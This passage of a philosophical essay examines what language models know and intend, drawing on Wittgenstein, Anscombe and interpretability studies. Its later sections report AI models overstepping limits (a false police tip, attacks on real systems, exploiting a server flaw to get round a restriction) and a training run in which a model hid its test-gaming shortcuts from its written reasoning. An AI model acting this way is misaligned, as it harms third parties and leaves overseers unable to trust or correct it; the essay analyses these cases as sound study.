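| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden when scoring answers from a model's activations gives a higher K than any scoring from its output probabilities. They tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher with a probe on the activations than with the best score from the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every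 wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

The probe can't have memorised who makes the B58, because it was trained on other questions. Its examples of correct answers were ones the model gave readily, so its training also didn't teach it to favour answers the model never gives. But Gekhman and colleagues go too far when they say that the model "perfectly knows" such an answer. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first of six answers but estimated its chance of being correct at only 0.465, which is less than even odds. That is a good hunch rather than perfect knowledge.

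The ranking also does not show that the model uses this information. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, but this shows only that the researchers could use the information.

### Lost keys

People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and the table contains something similar. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses", but it was almost certain to reply "True" when asked whether that answer was correct. (It was equally ready to accept "BMW Group".)

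In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied recall in much larger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They say a model encodes a fact if it can usually supply the missing name when given the original passage up to that point. They say it knows the fact only if it usually answers each of four questions correctly. For the Oasis fact, two differently worded questions would ask where the band first played, and two would ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. A model may be able to answer the first pair but not the second.

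GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they didn't reason first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. On multiple-choice questions, the models did no worse in the reverse direction. So they often had the fact about the Boardwalk but couldn't recall the band when given the club.

Calderon and colleagues treat knowing as an ability, much as Wittgenstein does at §150, but they set a stricter standard than ordinary speech. If Bob answers three of the four questions and gets stuck on the last, we may well say that he knows it but can't think of the name. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for this state in models by giving them only the first token of the answer and having them produce the rest. As a control, it compares the correct first token with the first tokens of wrong answers of the same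 type that are equally likely.

Training can also make recall easier. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers that a model gave only rarely, and the model began to give them reliably without learning any new facts. This works only if the correct answer sometimes appears, so the training would have almost nothing to reward on the 9% of questions where it never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

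These results refute the verbal test if "what it can put into words" means what a model says when asked. A defender of the test could instead count anything the model would say given the right cue, and then the facts about Oasis pass. But the cue has to be limited, because a model can repeat any sentence in its prompt, so anything sayable would otherwise pass.

### Reasoning without words

Models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps, and at each step they must turn their activations into a choice of token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that requirement. Their system, Coconut, feeds the model's final activations back in as its next input. They first trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with wordless ones a few at a time. Tests included school arithmetic and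 puzzles about invented categories, in which the model had to find a chain of statements linking a name such as Alex to the right category.

| Method | Arithmetic | Category puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with pause tokens instead of fed-back activations | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Shibo Hao told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "you don't need to transform your thoughts into language." When Hao and colleagues made a language model switch to words after one wordless step in a puzzle, its probabilities were spread over several categories. After two steps, one category had a probability of 0.87. They interpreted this as a search that keeps several paths open, whereas writing out a solution means committing to one.

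The last row of the table casts doubt on this, because a model with only pause tokens did almost as well on the puzzles. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, retrained such models and found the same search-like pattern in the ones without fed-back activations. When they removed the wordless steps from a trained Coconut model, its accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the puzzles, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. Part of the arithmetic drop may only mean that the model had little practice in answering without the steps, since a version trained on a more mixed schedule did better without them. But when the researchers gave models one arithmetic problem with the wordless steps from another, the output moved towards the other problem's answer. So the wordless steps help produce the answers in arithmetic, where written steps still do better,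 but contribute very little on the puzzles that seemed to show their advantage.

Ordinary models also compute things that they don't write down. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The model answered 20.6% of one set of factual questions correctly with no reasoning and 26.2% with this filler. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra length mattered, but accuracy fell again when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

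*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) separates three explanations of why written reasoning helps: the words carry the reasoning, hidden states carry it, or the model benefits from more computation of any kind. The filler result supports the third explanation over the first, but filler never helped as much as real reasoning. When Gekhman and colleagues gave a model only the facts it had mentioned in its reasoning, they recovered most of the benefit. So for recalling facts, the content of the words matters as well as the extra computation.

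### Silent words

A model that reasons without writing might still be using concepts that it has words for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) looked for such concepts in Claude. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the activation pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later, averaged over a thousand texts. They call these patterns the J-space. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the pattern for "spider" becomes active before it answers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

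The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. After the researchers suppressed it, Claude still wrote fluently and was about as good as before at finding facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This is the best experimental support so far for anything like the verbal test. It suggests that when Claude combines several steps silently, it uses things it could say.

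But as the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, acknowledges, the method can find only patterns tied to single tokens, so it misses many concepts that take several tokens to express. It also can't show whether other patterns stand for something Claude has no word for.

One of the experiments also counts against the verbal test. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude said it was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude wrote fluent Spanish. The information that the text was in Spanish was guiding Claude's writing while Claude reported something else. Claude can normally say that a passage is in Spanish. The researchers had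 to intervene to separate this report from the ability to write Spanish, which was possible only because the two depend on different states.

### Fluent and wrong

The wrong answer "BMW" is as fluent as the right answer, "Volvo Buses". On 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 of a model's answers were wrong. A wrong answer still represents a possible situation, as a false seating plan does, so it is a counterexample to the verbal test as a test of knowledge but not as a test of representing.

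A model can answer correctly without knowing the answer. If it guesses that a stranger was born on 4 May, it has about one chance in 365 of being right, and the answer will sound the same whether it is right or wrong. So asking a question in several wordings, as Calderon and colleagues do, is a better test of knowledge than asking it once.

Written reasoning can lower the chance of a false answer, but it can also raise it, because a model that has written a false claim then predicts its answer from text that includes that claim. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use a search tool to check each factual claim in its own reasoning, and found that answers were wrong much more often when the reasoning contained a false claim. The reader then gets a wrong answer with supporting detail, which looks better informed than a bare guess.

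### "It is raining and I do not believe it"

The sentence "It's raining and I don't believe it" could be true. I may be indoors, convinced that it's dry, while it rains outside, and Ann can sensibly say of me, "It's raining and he doesn't believe it." But I can't sensibly assert the first-person sentence myself. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in the 1940s, and Wittgenstein, who discusses them in Part II of the *Investigations*, called the puzzle Moore's paradox.

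Wittgenstein responds that "I believe it's raining" is usually more like a cautious way of saying that it's raining than a description of me, whereas "He believes it's raining" describes him. If there were a verb meaning "to believe falsely", he writes, it would lack "any significant first person present indicative". Gareth Evans later put the point as a method. If you ask me whether I believe that it's raining, I look out of the window, as I would if you asked me about the weather. This works only for my own beliefs, because to find out what someone else believes I have to attend to that person.

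*Belief in the Machine* (2024), by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, introduced a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks, "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. In the version published in 2025, GPT-4o got 98.2% right when X was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. When the false belief was somebody else's, as in "James believes that X", newer models got 95% right. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that language models can't reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact.

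Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested 18 expressions on ten open models in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* and found a less drastic explanation. In many cases, the models checked whether a claim was true and answered that instead of the question they were asked. On false claims, they were right 25.1% of the time when they did this in their written reasoning and 75.8% when they didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs like "believe" and "think", and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%.

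In Evans's terms, the models looked outward at the world to find out what the user believed. This also explains why, for "I seriously doubt that X", the models were right more often when X was false (69.1%) than when it was true (54.4%). A false claim deserves to be doubted, so a model that checks the claim will tend to answer yes and be right by accident.

The question is also strange, because somebody who says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" might be inviting a second opinion on X. One sentence of instruction removes much of the problem, so these models can separate a user's belief from the facts, though they often don't. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models.

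Chatbots sometimes come close to Moore's sentence when they state that Paris is the capital of France and add that, as an AI, they have no beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives what it calls the easiest argument that they do have beliefs. Models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and almost all philosophers hold that knowing something involves believing it, so models have beliefs. Someone who is sure that a chatbot has no beliefs can use the same link between knowledge and belief to conclude that it knows nothing. But nobody can accept both halves of the chatbot's statement at face value, as sincere assertions of the kind people make, because if the first half is a real assertion, it expresses a belief, and the second half is false.

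### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. The model uses two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum, as features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Neither route is enough by itself, since many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5, but together they leave only 95.

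When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no carrying in the calculation they traced. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add by being trained to predict the right digits, without being shown how.

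People also misdescribe how they do things. To turn left, a cyclist first steers slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean to the left. Most cyclists say they just turn the handlebars to the left. We don't conclude that they can't ride or that they're lying, but we wouldn't rely on their account to build a robot that rides a bicycle. Similarly, the model's explanation is poor evidence about how it adds, but it doesn't show that the model can't add.

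The comparison is imperfect because a child who explains carrying has usually done it with a pencil, so the explanation once described the child's own work. The model can also write out the carrying if asked to do the sum step by step. Its explanation then matches the written steps, though something like the two routes may still be producing each digit.

### Reports on inner states

To find out whether a model can ever report correctly on its own states, researchers need to know independently what those states are, so Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted known states into Claude. In experiments he first reported in 2025 and described again in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he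 might inject a "thought" this way, and he asked whether it noticed one.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Naming the concept would prove little by itself, because adding the pattern for "bread" should make the model talk about bread anyway. But in the successful cases, the model said that something had been injected before it mentioned the concept, so it can't have worked this out by reading its own words.

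In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a word that didn't fit into the model's reply, such as "bread" in a conversation about a painting, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the word appeared, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model was apparently using its earlier activations to answer, and altering them easily misled it.

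Wittgenstein writes that an "inner process" needs outward criteria (§580). The diarist who wrote "S" had none until he supposed that his entries coincided with a rise in blood pressure. Lindsey's records provide a similar outward check, so the model's reports can be right or wrong whether or not it feels anything.

Later studies repeated the result in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found it in models from two companies, but the result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A document explaining how a model could introspect lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although a similar document helped a Qwen model.

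*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced where the ability to detect injections comes from. Before its later training, Google's Gemma 3 said it detected an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards it gave no false alarms, but it detected only 10.8% of fairly weak injections. The researchers then removed the direction in its activations that is associated with refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of the trials without an injection. They suggest that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. If so, a chatbot's denial that it has inner states may reflect how developers trained it more than whether it can detect any.

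In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of always choosing the riskier option. The training data never described this habit, but the model afterwards described itself as inclined to take risks. It may not have been reporting on itself, because training might have given it a generally reckless manner that affected both its choices and its self-description.

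Dillon Plunkett and colleagues made that explanation less likely in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained models to choose between flats, between loans and between holidays according to a random weight for each feature. For a flat, the weights might be 70 for high ceilings, 10 for a short commute and −40 for a balcony. No familiar type of person talks like that, so a model couldn't get the numbers from a general manner. The models still estimated their own weights fairly well when asked, and practice at estimating some weights improved their estimates of others.

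Whether any of this is introspection depends partly on the definition. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan (2025) propose that a model introspects if it describes its own state correctly and that state helped to cause the description. Their example is a model's estimate of its temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. A model that has just written an unusual sentence may infer that its temperature is high.

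Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) object that anyone who read the sentence could make the same inference. They call a report introspective only if the model reaches it by a more reliable route than an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They also showed that models asked for a crazy sentence reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. Their objection to this example is right, because the program applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation, and the only trace of it available to the network is in the tokens already picked.

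The injection experiments do better by Song and colleagues' standard, because an outsider who read only the conversation couldn't tell that anything had been injected. But an outsider who could read the activations might detect the injection better than the model does, and with little computation. Whether the experiments meet the standard therefore depends on what we let the outsider see. This question hardly arises for people, since nobody can yet read another person's thoughts easily and reliably. But it would be odd if Ann could no longer introspect once someone built a good enough brain scanner. So Comşa and Shanahan's definition is more sensible, even though their own example is weak.

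### Seventeen million lines

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community that maintains Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

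According to the *Tractatus*, there is nothing here to know, though it seems natural to say that Claude now knows something nobody knew before. A sentence has sense only if it is true in some possible situations and false in others, and the primes couldn't have been distributed differently. Wittgenstein concludes, "Mathematical propositions express no thoughts" (6.21). He thinks we use them in life only to get from one ordinary sentence to another (6.211), as when we count three lights upstairs and two downstairs and infer that there are five.

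On this view there is no situation for Claude's activations to picture, so the structural test doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to Alpöge either, or to a child who has learned that 2 + 2 = 4. This verdict is consistent, but it is the same for somebody who has proved the Riemann hypothesis and somebody who has never heard of it.

Wittgenstein's later view, which judges knowledge by what someone can do, easily separates a proof checked in Lean from the fluent falsehoods that chatbots produce about buses. For mathematicians, producing a proof is the main way to show that one knows why a theorem is true, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. This makes the later view much more useful here than his earlier one. It also explains why we don't credit Lean with that knowledge, although Lean checked every line. Checking is one part of what mathematicians do with a proof, and Lean can't do the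 others, such as finding a proof or saying what its main idea is.

The proof's length is awkward for the later view, however. In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein says that we must be able to take a proof in. At one line a second, reading 17 million lines nonstop would take about 197 days. A version posted five days later, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), has 76,000 lines, which would take about 21 hours. Even that is too long to hold in mind, so a mathematician who knows the proof will know its plan and can work out the details of any part.

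We can ask the same of Claude. Researchers could open a new conversation, without the file, and give Claude a copy of the argument with one false step, or ask which parts would survive if a certain lemma failed. If Claude found the mistake and repaired the argument, it would know the proof the way mathematicians know theirs. If it could do this only with the file open, it would be like a mathematician who needs notes, as most would for a proof this long.

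## Intention: evidence from experiments and from systems at work

A mathematician who opens her notes in the middle of a proof can usually say what she is looking for. Claude also opens files, and its developers often describe it as trying to do things. Testing what Claude knows is not enough to show whether they are right, because two people can know the same things and intend different things.

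The *Tractatus* is little help with intention. At 6.423 Wittgenstein writes that we cannot speak of the will "as the subject of the ethical", and that the will as a phenomenon interests only psychology. He also denies any logical connection between willing and what happens (6.374). If Ann wants the hall light off and it goes off, these are two separate facts, and the second is "so to speak, a favour of fate". At 6.43 he says that good or bad willing can change only the limits of the world, not the facts. A log of what a chatbot did contains only facts, so we could never find the will in this sense in it. Extending the account of belief at 5.542 to intention doesn't help either, since the same picture can go with expecting, hoping or intending.

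G. E. M. Anscombe, who studied with Wittgenstein and translated the *Investigations*, gave an example in her book *Intention* (1957) that shows what is missing. A man goes shopping with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word. It would be absurd for the shopper to do the same, because his mistake was in what he did. The two lists are identical as pictures of a basket, but the men use them differently, and the later Wittgenstein would have told us to look at that use.

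### A certain question "Why?"

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. If someone asks why you jumped and you say that a bang startled you, you have given a cause and not a reason. The question also fails to apply if you can truthfully reply, "I wasn't aware I was doing that." It still applies if you answer "No particular reason", just as it makes sense to ask how much money you have in your pocket when you have none.

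Whether an action is intentional depends on how we describe it. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, so he saws the plank intentionally but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank. In Anscombe's main example, a man is pumping water into the tank of a house, and someone has poisoned the source. He moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people who live there. These are four descriptions of one action, and each later one gives the reason for the one before it. If he knows about the poison but only wants his wages, the chain of reasons stops at filling the tank. On Anscombe's account, he then doesn't poison them intentionally, though he may be just as guilty.

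The agent must also know what he is doing without observing it. You know that your knee is bent without looking at it, and the man at the pump doesn't watch his arm to find out what he is doing.

Anscombe holds that a cat has intentions even though it can't answer questions, because we can describe its crouching and creeping forward as stalking a bird. She thinks Wittgenstein was wrong to call the stalking a natural *expression* of intention (§647), and writes that one might as well say a car expresses its being about to stop by stalling. A machine could therefore meet her criterion without being able to explain itself. A machine that can talk is a harder case, because we have to decide how much weight to give its answers.

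### A rhyme chosen in advance

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. One might have expected a system that produces one token at a time to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

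When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit." When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" by mentioning a garden, though the line no longer rhymed. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some.

So the question of why the model wrote "like a starving" has a true answer, which is that it was leading up to "rabbit". The model also didn't get that word by reading its own line, because it hadn't written the line yet. This is at least similar to knowing what one is doing without observation.

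The "rabbit" features are more like the shopper's list than the detective's notes, because altering them changed the line, just as altering the list would change what the shopper bought. If they were only a forecast of how the line would end, as a sceptic might say, altering them would not have changed the line, just as altering the detective's notes would not change what the shopper bought.

The shopper, however, also counts the margarine as a mistake. To test whether a model would do the same, researchers could let it plan to end a line with "rabbit", force a different last word, and see whether it objected or rewrote the line. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" came close to this test. The model denied intending the inserted word unless he had also altered its earlier activations. If a model that had planned "rabbit" reacted in the same way, it would be hard to deny that it had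 intended to write that word. The intention would extend about eight words ahead and concern only the poem.

### Measures of intention

Few researchers can trace what happens inside a model in this way, and some have tried to define intention so that they can measure it from behaviour. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues ask whether an agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were already guaranteed.

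Suppose that Ann opens a window in a hot room. A cool room is worth 5 to her and the traffic noise costs her 2, so opening the window gives her 3 and leaving it shut gives her 0. If the room were going to be cool anyway, leaving the window shut would give her 5, and she wouldn't bother to open it. If the noise were going to be there anyway, leaving it shut would give her −2, and she would still open it. She therefore opens the window with the intention of cooling the room, and the noise is a side effect. In general, an agent that chooses *a* intends the outcome *X* if there is some alternative *b* such that

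expected value of *b*, with *X* as it would be under *a* ≥ expected value of *a*

The full definition also requires that *X* include no more than is needed to satisfy this condition. It correctly implies that the man at the pump doesn't intend the deaths of the people in the house, because he would still pump for his wages if they were going to die anyway.

Because nobody can look up how much a language model values an outcome, Ward and colleagues change the scenario so that the outcome is already certain and check whether the model changes its choice. They are in effect following up Anscombe's question with another, "Would you still do it if you didn't need to?" The weakness is that a model may choose what a sensible character in such a story would choose, without having any stake in the result.

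Tom Everitt and colleagues measure something else in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), namely how much of its ability a model uses on a goal that somebody has given it. In one kind of task, the model has to build a tall tower out of blocks whose heights it can measure only inaccurately. The researchers tested the component skills separately, worked out how well a model with those skills could do, and compared this with how well it did:

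(result − result of random choices) / (result its skills allow − result of random choices)

Suppose random choices would produce a 20 cm tower and the model's skills would allow a 50 cm one. If the model builds a 41 cm tower, it has gained 21 of the possible 30 cm and scores 0.7. Most models scored below 1, and urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. A low score means that a model can fail at something it is able to do, much as a bored student does. But the researchers set the goal, so the score can't be used to determine whether a model has any goals that nobody gave it.

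### The false tip

Models at work provide less tidy evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." On 18 July 2026 it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page contained no description of the killer. Claude submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty, and the police later found it in the site's records,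 marked as spam.

Like the man at the pump, Claude did several things at once. It typed a message, carried out an example task, submitted a form to the police and gave them false information. The easy answer to why it typed the message is that doing so was part of the example task. Anthropic thinks Claude had no further reason. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though the company adds that its view may change.

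The empty fields support Anthropic's reading, because somebody who wanted to draw detectives into a conversation would have left them a way to reply. Anthropic's ban on entering personal data would also explain the empty fields, but in that case Claude was following the rules of its task rather than pursuing the aims of a false witness.

However, the man who pumps for his wages knows that the water is poisoned. Claude may likewise have known that real investigators would receive a false statement, even if that wasn't its purpose. Researchers could test both possibilities by running the model again from the moment it reached the page. They could add a button that displays the completed form without sending it. If Claude were equally ready to press that button, then it didn't intend to send the form. They could also add a notice that detectives read every tip. If Claude still submitted the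 form, ignorance would no longer be a good explanation.

Anthropic has done something similar with more serious incidents, in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes editing a transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. So a belief that the target was simulated can't fully excuse it. But the models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide the evidence. All of this suggests that the harm was a side effect, like the traffic noise, and that the models gave it too little weight.

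### Whose intention "unintended" refers to

When Anthropic calls these actions unintended, it means that Anthropic didn't intend them. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also by Anthropic, uses "unsanctioned" in a similar way. The UK's AI Security Institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took "unsanctioned" actions that affected real people and organisations. The report explains that these went "beyond the intended scope of the evaluation", meaning the scope the evaluators intended. Neither word rules out that the model acted intentionally, just as a burglar acts intentionally but against the householder's intentions.

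Saying that people didn't intend a model's action is also ambiguous. They may have meant the model not to do it, or the possibility may never have occurred to them. The false tip seems to be the second kind, because Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases and anything destructive but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic can still say that it never meant Claude to send tips to the police, in the sense that it would have said no if someone had asked. Wittgenstein's teacher likewise meant 1002 to follow 1000, in the sense that the teacher would have given that answer if asked. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports another case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website "instead of stopping before submission".

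Denying that the model had an intention is much harder in the university server case. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file on request, used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server. We can ask "Why?" at each step, and the next step gives the answer. The steps have the same form as the pumping, and it is difficult even to describe them without saying "in order to".

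Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". On its Alignment Science Blog, it uses a stronger term, agentic misalignment, which it defines as a model pursuing "its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example to protect another model. As far as we know, Mythos Preview had no such motivation. It was trying to finish the analysis somebody had given it. Similarly, a courier who breaks a window to deliver a parcel intends to break it, even though someone else chose the errand.

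### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

A model's written reasoning is the obvious place to look for its reasons, but Google has shown how training can spoil this evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's safety work on a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. These shortcuts are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as storing the answers to the tests.

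Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, 112 unmentioned shortcuts out of 1,000 at the start would become about 459 out of 1,260 by the end. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the drop.

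Anyone who judged the model's intentions by what it wrote would have concluded that it was becoming more honest. What it wrote about its shortcuts at the start may well have been accurate, but training rewarded it for leaving that out.

The model may have kept choosing shortcuts for the same reason but stopped writing the reason down, or the shortcuts may have become automatic, so that nothing in the model marked them as shortcuts any longer. The difference matters on Anscombe's account because in the second case the model could truthfully say that it wasn't aware of what it was doing. Automatic actions can be intentional too. A driver changes gear without thinking about it, but knows at once what she is doing if a passenger asks. Researchers might be able to tell the two cases apart by finding activations that accompany the shortcuts the model admits to and checking whether the same activations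 accompany those it doesn't mention.

### The network, the conversation and the character

Wittgenstein's account of belief at Tractatus 5.542 needs a picture but no subject, whereas an intention does seem to need a subject. A shopping list guides the man who carries it, and if he buys margarine when butter is on the list, the mistake is his. With a language model, the subject could be at least three things: the trained network, a single conversation or run, or the character the model is playing.

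All 43 British evaluation runs used the same network, but the model went beyond the scope in only nine. If the intention to do so belonged to the network, it should have been there in the other 34 as well. It is more natural to say that the network has a tendency to form such intentions, as a person may have a tendency to lie without intending to lie now.

A single run seems a more promising candidate for having intentions, because it includes the steps and whatever connects them. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist who draws heavily on the later Wittgenstein, points out that one can suspend a language model after any token, for any length of time, without changing what it eventually writes. A cook with a pan on the boil can't stop like that. Being able to pause a model this way may seem to be an obstacle to saying it has intentions,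 but intentions survive interruptions quite well. If Bob intends to go to Leeds on Friday, he still intends it while he is asleep on Wednesday. He needs to wake up with the same plan, and the text of the conversation can preserve a model's plan through a pause. Shanahan also confines his discussion to systems like those of early 2024, without tools or lasting memory. A model working on a live server is more like the cook, because while it is paused, somebody may repair the flaw it was about to use.

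The third candidate comes from *Role play with large language models* (2023), in which Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Their example is the game of twenty questions. An honest player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot keeps its answers consistent and names an object at the end. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object, so its claim to have one in mind was part of the role it was playing.

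This is a good warning against believing a chatbot that says it has a plan, but it isn't true of every plan. In the rhyming experiment, "rabbit" was active before the line began. A reasoning model can also name its object in its reasoning and refer to it later, as a person might write it on paper.

According to a caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model "presented itself as someone who might have knowledge of the case". This involves two roles, a witness who wants the police to call and an assistant that wants to complete an example task. We shouldn't attribute the witness's wishes to Claude, just as an actor who plays a poisoner doesn't intend to poison anybody. But an actor who uses real poison isn't excused by being in character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds themselves point out that a system that only plays at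 having a motive can do as much damage as one that has it, once it can send emails or use other tools.

In the cases of the tip and the server, I would say the intention is best attributed to the run, except that many systems now keep notes from one run to the next. Several runs that share notes may carry out one plan, as nurses on different shifts do with a patient's chart. The intention then belongs to the whole sequence of runs.

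### Having goals and being predictable

Many critics would say it is a mistake to look for a bearer of the intention, since models have no goals. On their view, training rewarded the network for predicting text and later for getting high scores, and any goals belong to the people who use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw a related conclusion about the intentions they think meaning requires. The critics' view explains the false tip well, since forms of that kind attract such messages and Claude produced one.

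Claude can't have been reproducing a familiar text word for word in the server case, because it had to find and exploit a flaw in code that it had only just copied. The training objective also doesn't rule out that a network contains something that works as a goal. Evolution selected only for leaving descendants, and it produced cats that stalk birds. We can learn what training favoured from the objective, but we have to examine the network to find out what resulted. In the rhyming experiment, the researchers found a state that represented the end of the line and shaped the words leading up to it.

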